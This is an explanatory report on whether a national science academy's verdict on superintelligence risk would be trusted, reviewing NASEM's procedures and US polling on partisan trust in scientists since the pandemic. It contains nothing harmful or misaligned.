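# Public and partisan trust in science academies as judges of contested risks

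## What science academies do and what it means to trust one

A science academy is a body of scientists that elects its own members. Many academies also advise governments, often about how dangerous something is, such as a pesticide, a vaccine or a warming climate. Some campaigners now want a similar scientific judgment about superintelligence, meaning AI that would outdo every human at most intellectual tasks. An academy is an obvious choice to make that judgment, but it is much less clear that people would believe it, especially in the United States, where Democrats and Republicans already disagree about how much to trust scientists.

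The demand comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on October 22, 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would be lifted only with "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The Statement has drawn tens of thousands of signatures. Early signatories included AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

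The Statement doesn't specify who would declare the consensus, how many scientists must agree, which fields they must come from, or how safe a system must be. The signatories don't seem to have a single standard in mind. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, describes the proposal as a requirement for "adequate safety measures". A panel of experts could honestly find that a system met Russell's standard but not Bengio's.

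The condition about buy-in makes public belief important. A finding that half the country dismissed might still count as scientific consensus, but it would hardly produce strong public buy-in. This holds even if the institute's own polling suggests that most Americans like the idea of waiting for scientists to agree.

Lawmakers have not filled the gap with an academy either. In September 2026, Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would create a federal agency to enforce the ban and a board of AI experts to advise it. Their summary of the bill mentions no academy and no finding that would end the ban. Still, an academy has some advantages over a new board. It already exists, has a published procedure, and routinely tells governments what the evidence supports.

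### How an academy reaches a verdict

The US National Academy of Sciences (NAS) is a private nonprofit whose charter Abraham Lincoln signed in 1863. Membership is an honor for original research. In April 2026 the NAS announced that it had elected 120 members and 25 international members, bringing the totals to 2,705 members and 557 international members. Most of the new members don't work on AI. The group includes ecologists, astronomers, former Treasury secretary Janet Yellen, a few computer scientists, and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, one of the companies building the most advanced AI.

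NAS and its sister academies for engineering and medicine form the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (NASEM), which issues expert reports. Academies in other countries include Britain's Royal Society, Germany's Leopoldina, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution that also runs a large network of research institutes.

When a newspaper reports that "the National Academies found" something, the finding comes from a committee of perhaps fifteen or twenty people, not from a vote of the 2,705 members. According to the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, about 6,000 experts volunteer for NASEM's projects each year, and they need not be elected members. The National Academies still publish the committee's report as their own. A NASEM verdict, meaning its published finding on a question of risk, is therefore one committee's agreed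 view, which has passed outside review. Such a verdict deserves respect, but it isn't quite the same as "broad scientific consensus".

EPA (2016), a document from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes how NASEM produces a report. NASEM's staff and board members first agree with the sponsor on the study's duration, its cost and a "statement of task", which sets out the questions. NASEM then selects and approves a committee, whose members meet, gather information, deliberate and write a draft before it goes to reviewers.

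An academy study's sponsor can be the very agency under examination. In January 2026, Congress ordered NASA to contract with the National Academies (NASEM) for a study of recent budget, staffing and facilities decisions at NASA's Goddard center, titled *Assessment of the Technical and Scientific Capabilities at NASA Goddard*. Congress wanted the study expedited, but NASEM set the public briefing for December 4, nearly eleven months later.

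The National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project* explains how outsiders can send feedback on a study and request the written materials that outside parties gave the committee. The review is more private. Under the Academies' guidelines, reviewers comment anonymously and assess whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings. One or two external experts then judge the committee's response. Neither the sponsor nor the public may see the findings until the review is over and every author has approved the revised draft. The Academies publish the reviewers' names when the report is released but never their comments, which lets reviewers be blunt but also prevents a suspicious reader from finding out what the experts argued about.

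Zhang (2026) reported in *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* that the National Research Council, NASEM's operating arm, pays for its direct work mainly with funds from the National Science Foundation, NASA and the Department of Energy. Philanthropies and companies also sponsor studies. The council's spending fell from $205 million in 2024 to $189 million in 2025. It also lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000.

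In *Process*, NASEM claims full autonomy from sponsors and donors. The review rules support that claim for a study's findings, which sponsors do not see before sign-off. The claim is weaker for the study's questions, which sponsors help write. A funder can also have influence without intervening in a report. Randy Schekman, who chairs a current NAS study, told Zhang that the leadership had "tried to keep a low profile" to avoid inflaming the Trump administration.

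There is a real chance that NASEM would decline to study superintelligence. Its principles exclude work "for which an evidence base is insufficient" and commit it to avoiding projects that would require value judgments. Kearney (2026), in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, lists NASEM's recent work on AI and jobs, biotechnology and cybersecurity, but nothing on superintelligence.

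A verdict on superintelligence runs into both problems. The evidence would have to come largely from weaker systems and from theory. Calling superintelligence "safe" would also mean finding the risk acceptably low, and no committee can measure how much risk is acceptable in exchange for, say, faster cures. The National Academies' review guidelines do allow conclusions that rest mainly on value judgments, provided the committee says so and explains its reasoning. A sponsor could also ask a narrower question, such as how likely a particular method of control is to fail, and let Congress decide how much risk is acceptable. That report would be easier to write and defend, but it would not be the declaration that the Statement's signatories have in mind.

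### What trust consists of

Trusting a source means relying on it for claims one cannot check. People trust a source when they think it is competent, honest and concerned for the public, and a source can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Academies are strongest on competence, but they do make mistakes. In November 2026 NASEM delayed a report on corrections and retractions in science by five days because some citations gave authors the wrong first names. The National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) explained that the cited works were real and relevant, and that an AI-detection tool had flagged nothing in the text. The errors were small, but the report had already been through a citation check, and outsiders can spot a wrong name, while very few can assess a committee's reasoning.

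Doubts about honesty often start with money. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2021), a watchdog group, criticized a 14-member NASEM committee on which two members had disclosed conflicts of interest and seven more had undisclosed ties. It also complained that NASEM had taken millions of dollars from drug companies and gave an incomplete picture of this funding in a report on alleged overcharging by drug makers. This doesn't prove that the committee's findings were wrong. But people who cannot check the findings have to judge them by other evidence, and it would be reasonable for them to consider that nine of the fourteen members had ties, most of them undisclosed.

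Concern for the public is harder to document. Someone might believe that a panel of AI researchers is brilliant and truthful but still suspect that they care more about building the technology than about what happens to truck drivers.

Trust in scientists, trust in an academy, belief in one of its verdicts and support for a policy are four separate attitudes, and a survey that measures one of them is weak evidence about the others. A woman may trust scientists in general, including her doctor, but regard the national academy as a Washington club. Her brother may trust the academy but think one of its verdicts is wrong. A neighbor may believe an "unsafe" verdict on superintelligence but oppose a ban because he expects China to go ahead regardless. Someone else may support the ban to protect jobs, without having any opinion of the academy.

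### From verdict to acceptance

Between an academy's verdict and a public that accepts the consequences there are five steps. People have to hear of the verdict, recognize the source, judge the source trustworthy, change their belief, and accept what follows from it. Suppose that an academy finds the well water in a farming district unsafe for babies, because of nitrate from fertilizer, and that the county proposes a tax to pay for a new supply. The verdict can fail at any of the five:

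- **Hearing.** The regional paper covers the finding. A young father who doesn't read the paper goes on mixing formula with water from the tap.
- **Recognizing.** His cousin sees a post online that begins "scientists say", assumes that a bottled-water company is behind it, and scrolls on.
- **Judging.** A farmer knows exactly what the academy is. He has heard that two of the committee's members consult for a firm that makes water filters, and he reads no further.
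- **Believing.** A grandmother thinks well of the academy, but she raised four children on that water and all of them are healthy. The report leaves her a little less sure than before, and still fairly sure that the water is fine.
- **Accepting.** A retired teacher believes every word and votes against the tax. In his view the farms should pay.

None of these people is being especially foolish. If four people in five got past each step, only about a third would get past all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The real proportions surely differ between steps, and the order isn't strict either, because people often judge a source by its verdict as well as a verdict by its source. The farmer, for example, might have forgiven the consultants if the committee had declared his water clean.

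### Why a contested risk is harder

Anyone can check an eclipse prediction by going outside at the announced minute, and after enough correct predictions people believe astronomers without thinking about it. The nitrate finding is harder to check, but a skeptic can at least pay a second laboratory to test the well. A skeptic has no similar way to check a panel's verdict on superintelligence. Fully testing a "safe" verdict would mean building the superintelligence, and an "unsafe" verdict that kept a ban in place might never be tested, so people have to rely on their judgment of the panel's members.

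Experts disagree about whether advanced AI could escape human control, which PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026) described as a long-running debate. Hinton and Bengio worry that it could. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as something like "a separate species". Whatever an academy decided, someone who disliked its conclusion could find a well-qualified scientist who disagreed with it.

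Many people would have reason to dislike it. In ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), the technology-policy think tank's president called a ban "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs and lower prices. The Statement's backers fear lost livelihoods, lost freedoms and possibly human extinction. With that much at stake, whichever side loses is likely to attack the panel, and bystanders will find it hard to tell a fair complaint about the experts from anger at their answer.

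NASEM has already been through this over climate change. *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* (Zhang, 2026) reported that in July 2026, days after NASEM released a report on the links between climate change and extreme weather, President Trump told officials to consider cutting off its federal funds. By early August, NASEM had backtracked on a separate climate science chapter, according to *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026). *A dispute involving the National Academies* (Federal News Network, 2026) shows that the fight over funding was still going on in late September. Someone who cannot check the climate science might conclude from this that the academies are biased or, after the August retreat, that they give way under pressure. Either conclusion would make the academies' next verdict harder for that person to believe.

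## How trust in scientists is measured and how it changed after COVID-19

People are more likely to accept an academy's verdict if they already trust scientists, and pollsters have asked Americans about that trust since the 1970s. Some surveys show that it fell steeply during the COVID-19 pandemic and others show that it hardly changed, though many politicians and journalists believe it collapsed. Much of the disagreement between surveys comes from how pollsters word the question and which answers they count as trust.

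### What pollsters ask

The most quoted figures come from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. Pew asks people how much confidence they have, "if any", in various groups "to act in the best interests of the public". Respondents can answer a great deal, a fair amount, not too much or none at all. Half the sample rates "scientists" and the other half "medical scientists".

Pew's wording directly measures only whether people think scientists care about the public, not whether they think scientists are competent or honest. Someone who thought epidemiologists meant well but couldn't forecast anything could consistently answer "a great deal".

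In the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running academic survey from the University of Chicago, interviewers instead name several institutions, including the "scientific community", and ask how much confidence respondents have in "the people running" them. The possible answers are "a great deal", "only some" and "hardly any" (Milkoreit and Smith, 2024, *Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States*). The people who run science presumably include the heads of academies, so this is as close as the long-running surveys come to a question about academies. However, respondents may have been thinking of university presidents or of scientists they had recently seen on television.

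Gallup asks about institutions themselves and only sometimes includes science. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), interviewers offered four answers, "a great deal", "quite a lot", "some" and "very little". Gallup counts only the first two in its headline figure.

A moderately trusting person would probably tell Pew "a fair amount", which Pew includes in its headline figure for confidence, and tell Gallup "some", which Gallup leaves out. This may partly explain why 61% of adults had confidence in science in June 2025, according to Gallup's *Democrats' Confidence in U.S. Institutions Sinks to New Low*, while Pew found 77% confident in scientists four months later.

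### Pew's figures before and after the pandemic

In April 2020, 87% of American adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. The figure fell to 73% in October 2023, then rose to 76% in October 2024 and 77% in October 2025. Alec Tyson of Pew described the rise from 2023 to 2024 as statistically significant, according to APS News (2024). The one-point rise in 2025 could easily be chance, since the margin of error for half of Pew's 2025 sample is about 2.4 points.

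*Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) breaks down Pew's results by party, counting people who lean toward a party as its supporters. All figures in this table are percentages.

| Confidence in scientists | Jan 2019 | Apr 2020 | Nov 2020 | Dec 2021 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2024 | Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a fair amount: all adults | 86 | 87 | 84 | 77 | 73 | 76 | 77 |
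| At least a fair amount: Democrats | 91 | 91 | 91 | 90 | 86 | 88 | 90 |
| At least a fair amount: Republicans | 82 | 85 | 77 | 63 | 61 | 66 | 65 |
| A great deal: all adults | 35 | 39 | 39 | 29 | 23 | 26 | 28 |
| A great deal: Democrats | 43 | 52 | 55 | 43 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| A great deal: Republicans | 27 | 27 | 22 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

Republicans' confidence in scientists fell 22 percentage points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has stayed between 61% and 66% since. Democrats' confidence dipped slightly and then recovered. The gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from 6 percentage points to 27 and stood at 25 in October 2025. About 46% of adults in Pew's survey are Republicans or lean Republican, so their 20-point fall between April 2020 and October 2025 accounts for roughly nine of the ten points the public lost overall (0.46 × 20 ≈ 9).

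If only "a great deal" of confidence counts as trust, trust among Democrats also fell, from 52% in April 2020 to 44% in October 2025. This mostly reversed a rise in the pandemic's first year, since the figure had been 43% in January 2019. Republicans had no such rise, and the share of them with a great deal of confidence halved.

The stricter measure also shows the parties dividing earlier. In April 2020 they were already 25 points apart on having a great deal of confidence in scientists, up from 16 points in January 2019, but only 6 points apart on having at least a fair amount.

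Whether confidence in scientists has fallen also depends on the starting year. *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, quotes a 2025 executive order in which President Trump said that public confidence in scientists had "fallen significantly" over five years. He was right about those five years, but confidence has not declined overall since 2016, when Pew first asked the question. That year, 76% of adults had at least a fair amount of confidence and only 21% had a great deal. Both figures were slightly higher in October 2025.

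Comparing figures from different pollsters can make a fall in trust look bigger. The Survey Center on American Life (2023) reported that confidence in scientists dropped from 86% in January 2019 to 69% in May 2023, and from 82% to 56% among Republicans. Its 2019 figures are identical to Pew's, but Pew found 73% of all adults and 61% of Republicans confident in autumn 2023. It seems more likely that some of the reported drop comes from comparing two different surveys than that confidence recovered over the summer.

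Surveys also miss people who refuse to talk to pollsters. Kennedy and Kikuchi report that 87% of the panel members whom Pew approached in October 2025 responded, but the response rate falls to 3% when it includes everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Pew adjusts its results to match the population on age, education, party and other traits, but it can't do the same for distrust of experts because it has no independent count of how many people feel it. If people who distrust experts are also more likely to avoid pollsters, real confidence is lower than 77%, although the trend could still be about right.

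### How the cut-off changes the story

Whether trust in scientists appears to have fallen in the General Social Survey (GSS) can depend on which answers count as trust. Pearson reports that the share of Americans with at least some confidence in the scientific community stayed above 80% from 1973 to 2024. The share with a great deal of confidence dropped sharply in 2022, but the main shift was to the middle answer, which still counts as at least some confidence.

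It's debatable whether "only some" confidence in scientists should count as trust. Someone who gives that answer will probably believe astronomers about the next eclipse, but if her party's leaders attack a finding about a contested risk, she has less reason to stick with the scientists than someone with "a great deal" of confidence. An academy that judges such risks should therefore worry about the decline in people reporting "a great deal" of confidence, even if the combined share for both answers looks steady.

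Milkoreit and Smith used the GSS to estimate how likely liberals and conservatives were to have a great deal of confidence, after adjusting for age, education and other traits. Between 2016 and 2022, the figure rose from 52% to 60% among liberals and fell from 37% to 30% among conservatives. It reached 72% among liberals in 2021, but that estimate may be less reliable because the pandemic forced the GSS to change its methods that year. These estimates start earlier than Pew's party figures in the table above, which begin in 2019, and they show that part of the gap opened because liberals came to trust scientists more.

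Republicans and Democrats have swapped places on confidence in science. In the 1970s Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to have a great deal of confidence in scientists, according to a Harvard Kennedy School summary of GSS research. Gallup's *Democratic, Republican Confidence in Science Diverges* reports that the national total fell only from 70% in 1975 to 64% in 2021. Over the same period, the Star-Telegram reported, confidence fell from 72% to 45% among Republicans and rose from 67% to 79% among Democrats, turning a five-point Republican lead into a 34-point Democratic one. Gallup's national total was 61% in 2025, and Gallup left science off its list in June 2026.

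Harvard's Shorenstein Center found a much steeper recent fall by counting only people with "high trust" in scientists. Their share of Americans fell from 58% in 2020 to 36% in 2025. It fell from 54% to 26% among Republicans and from 67% to 50% among Democrats, who lost only one point on Pew's broad measure.

Some survey questions don't show a decline in trust. In September 2025 NORC, which runs the GSS, repeated some of the survey's older questions, such as whether scientists are always "prying into things" they should leave alone, and found a modest increase in trust toward scientific inquiry. People can also value science without believing it. In *Americans' multidimensional relationship with science*, Johnson (2026) reports that 68% of 1,854 US residents surveyed in 2021 thought science had value to society, but only 43% thought it was credible.

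### Annenberg's five factors

Researchers connected with the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania have tried to separate the opinions that a single confidence question lumps together. They found that answers to 13 questions about science and scientists fell into five clusters, which they called Factors Assessing Science's Self-Presentation, or FASS:

- Credibility: are scientists competent and trustworthy, and do they share the respondent's values?
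- Prudence: does science avoid replacing old problems with new ones?
- Unbiasedness: do scientists overcome their biases and give the public unbiased conclusions?
- Self-correction: do scientists prevent fraud, own up to mistakes and catch errors through peer review?
- Benefit: do scientists' findings help the country and people like the respondent?

These factors predict whether people want more public funding for science. In later research, the same team found that the factors helped explain the link between watching outlets such as Fox News and beliefs about climate change. The news may change what viewers think of scientists, which then changes what they believe about the climate. It could also be that people who already doubt climate change dislike climate scientists and choose a channel that matches their views.

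*Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* (Lupia, Allison and colleagues, 2024) reports on an Annenberg survey of 1,638 US adults from February 2023, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. Most respondents agreed that scientists are competent (81%), trustworthy (70%) and honest (68%). The results on bias are the most relevant to an academy. Only 42% agreed that scientists in general "are able to overcome their human and political biases", and 8% agreed strongly.

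Only a minority think scientists are controlled by their biases, as 30% disagreed with the statement and 28% neither agreed nor disagreed. Even more people, 45%, took neither side on whether scientists share their values, while 42% agreed and 13% disagreed.

People sounded more suspicious when they had to choose between two outcomes. 70% thought scientists would not publish a result that went against the interests of the organization running the study. NASEM's rule that sponsors can't see findings before the review ends would reassure only people who know about it. In the same survey, 84% said it was important for scientists to disclose their funders, so undisclosed ties like those POGO criticized could seriously harm an academy.

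Between February 2023 and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's combined surveys from November 2023 and February 2024, the share of respondents calling scientists competent fell from 77% to 70%, and the share calling them trustworthy fell from 67% to 59%. Lupia and colleagues reported slightly higher figures for the same February 2023 survey, perhaps because the researchers handled missing answers differently. The decline is probably more reliable than the exact percentages, and it fits with Pew's low point in October 2023.

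### A crisis of science or of institutions?

If scientists lost the public's trust through something they did, an academy might need to distance itself from them or change how it works. If Americans instead lost confidence in every institution, an academy could do less about it, but it might still be more believable than anyone else.

Lupia and colleagues favor the second explanation, concluding that confidence in science had declined about as much as confidence in other institutions, or less. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a co-author, told Pearson that there is "an institutional crisis that is being reflected in science". A council that NASEM set up produced the study, so its authors had some reason to welcome this conclusion, but anyone can check it against the published figures.

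Pew asked about eight groups in both 2020 and 2023, and confidence in all eight fell. The table shows the percentage of adults with at least a fair amount of confidence in each group. Most of the figures for 2020 and 2023 are sums of two rounded numbers, so they could be off by a percentage point.

| Group | Apr 2020 | Oct 2023 | Change, 2020–2023 | Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School principals | 83 | 66 | −17 | 70 |
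| Scientists | 87 | 73 | −14 | 77 |
| Business leaders | 48 | 35 | −13 | 37 |
| Elected officials | 36 | 25 | −11 | 27 |
| The military | 83 | 74 | −9 | 75 |
| Police officers | 78 | 69 | −9 | 70 |
| Religious leaders | 63 | 54 | −9 | 57 |
| Journalists | 48 | 42 | −6 | 47 |

Lupia and colleagues are right that many other groups also lost trust, but "similar or less" slightly understates scientists' loss. In percentage points, only school principals lost more. Relative to where they started, scientists fared better, losing about a sixth of their support while elected officials lost nearly a third. Scientists still ranked at or near the top in 2025.

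Gallup's figures support the idea that confidence in institutions has fallen generally. Confidence fell between June 2020 and June 2026 in all 16 institutions that appear in both sets of results, including banks, newspapers and the Supreme Court. Average confidence across the 14 institutions that Gallup has followed since 1993 was 27% in 2026, according to Axios' *America's trust in institutions keeps tanking* (2026). Some of the declines are partly the end of a pandemic boost. Confidence in the medical system, for example, rose from 36% in 2019 to 51% in 2020, then fell to 28% in 2026.

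A general loss of confidence in institutions doesn't explain the gap between the parties' trust in scientists. Gallup found that after Trump returned to office in 2025, Republicans' average confidence in nine institutions rose by nine points to 37%, while Democrats' fell to 26%. But Pew found that the share of Republicans confident in scientists barely changed, from 66% in October 2024 to 65% a year later, while 90% of Democrats remained confident in them. Gallup and Pew ask different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that something specific to scientists lowers Republicans' confidence in them.

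*Political polarization of trust in science*, published in the journal *Public Understanding of Science* in July 2026, takes a similar view. It argues that the two parties had long been moving in opposite directions and continued to do so during the pandemic, and that there was no universal decline. Milkoreit and Smith are more worried. They suggest the divide could reach a "tipping point" after which it would sustain itself, although they note that earlier swings in trust never lasted more than two or three years. In Pew's surveys, Republicans' confidence in scientists stayed low for nearly four years, from December 2021 to October 2025, with only a slight recovery.

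"Crisis" therefore describes the public as a whole poorly. It fits Republicans better, but it is easy to exaggerate their distrust, since nearly two thirds of them still have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (Schulman, Druckman and colleagues, 2025) found that Democrats think the partisan divide is more than twice as large as it really is.

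### From scientists in general to one verdict

When a survey asks about scientists in general, people can think of any scientists they like. Someone who tells Pew that she has a fair amount of confidence in scientists may be thinking of the people who developed her mother's cancer drug, not a committee that declared a pesticide safe.

British adults trust some types of scientists more than others. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) reported that 63% of 4,262 adults surveyed rated their overall trust in scientists at seven out of ten or higher. The share was 54% for climate scientists, 42% for scientists in government and 34% for those in private companies. An academy committee may well include people from all three groups.

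More people can take a side when a survey question names a disputed topic than when it asks about scientists in general. In the February 2023 Annenberg survey, Lupia and colleagues found that 53% of Americans thought scientists gave the public unbiased conclusions about their field, 22% disagreed and 24% took neither side. On the risks and benefits of COVID-19 vaccines, 59% thought the conclusions were unbiased, 28% disagreed and 13% took neither side. Fewer people would probably also be undecided about a verdict on a contested risk than a general poll suggests, and some of those who took a side would oppose the scientists.

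Trust can still help predict what people do. Lupia and colleagues describe a study that followed residents of five states from April 2020 to March 2021, in which people with more trust in health authorities were more likely to say they would get vaccinated. But the researchers asked about specific sources, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Anthony Fauci, and two of their three questions were about what those sources said about the coronavirus. This is much closer to asking about a verdict than Pew's question is.

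Surveys of trust are an even weaker guide to whether people would accept a policy. In October 2024, Pew found that 66% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists but, according to APS News, only 26% thought scientists were better than other people at making science policy decisions. Among Democrats, the figures were 88% and 58%. Many people in both parties evidently trust scientists' intentions without wanting them to decide policy.

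## Why Republicans and Democrats came to differ over scientists

Republicans once trusted scientists slightly more than Democrats did, but now trust them much less. Some researchers suggest that voters changed parties, that science became too closely tied to regulation, or that scientists took sides in elections. Others blame the pandemic, or a habit of trusting only the institutions that one's own party controls. The reason matters to an academy because a Republican who dislikes climate regulation might still listen to a finding about AI, while one who sees scientists as Democrats probably wouldn't.

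### Voters who changed parties

Gauchat (2012), in *Politicization of Science in the Public Sphere*, tracked confidence in the scientific community among conservatives, moderates and liberals in the General Social Survey from 1974 to 2010. Conservatives began the period with the most confidence and ended it with the least. According to Cofnas and colleagues, in *Larregue’s Critique of Cofnas et al. (2017)*, the share of conservatives with a great deal of confidence fell from 49% to 38%, while the share of liberals rose from 48% to 50%. Poor schooling doesn't explain the fall, since conservatives did not become less educated over those years and those with graduate degrees lost confidence too.

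The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values shape beliefs about risk, sharply objected to how people were using Gauchat's study. It pointed out that conservatives had ranked the scientific community second among 13 institutions throughout the period, and that fewer than 10% of them had "hardly any" confidence in it. This is a fair point about the level of trust, but Gauchat's finding was about the trend. Li and Qian later found, in *Polarization of public trust in scientists between 1978 and 2018* (2022), that many conservatives began to lose trust in scientists completely between 2008 and 2018.

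Gauchat found a gap between conservatives and liberals but none between Republicans and Democrats over the whole period. Party and ideology overlapped less in those decades than they do now, so the parties could have come to differ in their trust in scientists simply because voters switched parties. Schulman and colleagues argue that this is largely what happened. The same groups have trusted scientists least for more than fifty years, including women, Black Americans, rural residents, religious people and those without college degrees. Many religious and less educated voters moved to the Republican Party and kept their doubts about scientists.

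James Druckman, one of Schulman's co-authors, illustrated this in a lecture summarized in the Institute for Social Research's *States of Distrust* (2026). He plotted the states by their trust in scientists and their COVID-19 vaccination rates, then colored each by its presidential vote. The colors showed no pattern when he used the 1976 vote, but when he used the 2016 vote, Democratic states clustered where trust and vaccination were high and Republican states where both were low.

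This can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 60% of graduates and 40% of other people have a great deal of confidence in scientists. If 70% of a party's voters are graduates, 54% of its voters will have that much confidence (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40), compared with 46% in a party where 30% are graduates. If the parties swapped voters, the other party would have the eight-point lead.

But sorting by education can explain less than half of the gap between the parties. *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (Tyson and Kennedy 2024), a Pew Research Center report, found that 34% of college graduates and 22% of other adults had a great deal of confidence in scientists. Even if one party had consisted entirely of graduates and the other had had none, those figures would have produced a gap of 12 points, but the actual gap was 28. Democrats without a degree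 were also more than twice as likely as Republicans with one to have that much confidence, 34% to 15%. Religion and rural life add to the effect of education, but they would have to add a great deal to explain the rest of the gap.

Sorting is also slow, whereas the gap between the parties in the GSS grew from 9 points in 2018 to 30 in 2021, according to *Amidst the pandemic, confidence in the scientific community becomes increasingly polarized* (2022) by AP-NORC (a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC). Distrust of science may itself have led some voters to change parties. In *The Strange New Politics of Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Mills and St. Clair (2025) argue that the political right increasingly attracts people who distrust science. They point to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a vaccine critic once on the left who became a Republican president's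 health secretary. It is hard to distinguish such converts from Republicans who changed their minds about scientists when surveys sample different people each time. Still, it would take an implausible number of converts to widen the gap by 21 points in three years, even allowing for the GSS's change of method in 2021. Sorting probably explains much of the slow growth before 2018 but rather little of the jump that followed.

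### Science that regulates

Gauchat's own explanation was that governments had changed what they used science for. From the 1970s on, bodies such as the Environmental Protection Agency relied on scientists to set limits on pollution, and conservatives generally oppose regulation. A factory owner who might have associated scientists with radar and penicillin in 1955 might just as easily have associated them, by 1985, with a limit on what he could pour into the river.

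If that is right, conservatives should distrust some scientists more than others. Li and Qian report that McCright and colleagues found this pattern in 2013. Liberals trusted scientists who studied the environment and public health, while conservatives trusted those whose work brought economic benefits. Li and Qian also report that Blank and Shaw asked 2,000 registered voters that same year how far they would defer to scientists on policy questions. Republicans scored below the midpoint on issues such as global warming, mandatory health insurance, evolution and adoption by same-sex couples. The last two have nothing to do with regulating business, so religion and morality must matter as well.

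Liberals also resist findings they dislike. Milkoreit and Smith report from research on motivated reasoning that liberals and conservatives alike judge evidence by whether its conclusion suits their own side when a finding threatens their values. Gauchat said in Live Science's *Conservatives Losing Trust in Science, Study Finds* that skepticism about scientists in Europe and Japan usually comes from the left, perhaps because the disputes there are about genetically modified food and nuclear power. By contrast, the Democrats in Blank and Shaw's survey deferred to scientists on every issue, including nuclear power, although it is easy to promise deference before hearing an unwelcome finding.

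The bigger problem with this explanation is that Republicans no longer seem to prefer industry's scientists. Mills and St. Clair cite a 2023 survey in which Republicans and Democrats distrusted industry research equally, and a 2024 survey in which people who called themselves "extremely conservative" were the most likely to have no trust in research by tech companies. A dislike of regulation can't explain why the share of Republicans with a positive view of the pharmaceutical industry fell from 45% in 2020 to 13% in 2023, ten points below the share of Democrats.

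### Scientists who take sides

Cofnas and colleagues blame scientific institutions, which they accuse of misrepresenting findings to promote liberal causes. *Trends in American scientists' political donations and implications for trust in science* disputes this, reporting no solid evidence that scientists distort research for liberal ends. It cites a study of psychology papers in which findings with a liberal slant were as likely to replicate as those with a conservative one.

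Scientists can do careful research and still look partisan. The same article notes that the share of conservative Republicans who saw scientists as liberal rose from 28% in 2009 to 42% in 2014. They had some grounds for this view, since only 6% of scientists in a 2009 Pew survey called themselves Republicans. In April 2017, scientists and their supporters held hundreds of marches, and most participants blamed Republicans for scientists' worsening working conditions. Li and Qian report that a survey by Motta found that liberals' opinions of scientists improved immediately after the marches, while conservatives' opinions worsened. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effect of other news that month.

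In October 2020, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the effect of telling people about the endorsement. The online experiment recruited 4,260 American adults in late July and early August 2021, and the analysis covers the 3,885 who leaned toward Biden or Trump. A random half read a summary of the endorsement, with a screenshot and a link, while the other half read about *Nature*'s new page design.

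The table gives the effect of reading about the endorsement, in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. A fall of 0.85 would move someone from the middle of the sample to roughly the bottom fifth. The last column shows how far Trump supporters already stood below Biden supporters among people who read about page design instead.

| Belief | Effect on Trump supporters | Effect on Biden supporters | Existing gap |
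|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* gives informed advice | −0.85 | +0.11 | 0.39 |
| *Nature* is unbiased on contentious issues | −0.63 | +0.05 | 0.66 |
| US scientists give informed advice | −0.13 | +0.05 | 0.76 |
| US scientists are unbiased on contentious issues | −0.16 | +0.02 | 0.94 |
| At least 90% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate | −0.05 | +0.03 | 0.59 |

Among Biden supporters, only the rise in the first row was statistically significant. Among Trump supporters, every fall was significant except the one in the last row. Trump supporters also acted on their distrust when Zhang offered everyone articles about vaccines and new variants of the virus. In the comparison group, 37% of them asked for *Nature*'s articles, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. The endorsement did not noticeably change anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

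Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement "not likely at all" lost two to three times as much trust as those who had assumed there was one. This suggests that they learned something about the journal and weren't just reacting to a mention of politics. Nobody questioned them again, so it is unknown how long the effect lasted.

The climate result is the most interesting one for an academy. Zhang showed participants a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and reminded the first group of the endorsement. Trump supporters in that group had just rated *Nature* as much less trustworthy, yet they were about as likely as other Trump supporters to accept the claim. Most of them had presumably made up their minds about the climate years earlier, however, so distrust might have a larger effect on whether they accept a verdict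 on something new.

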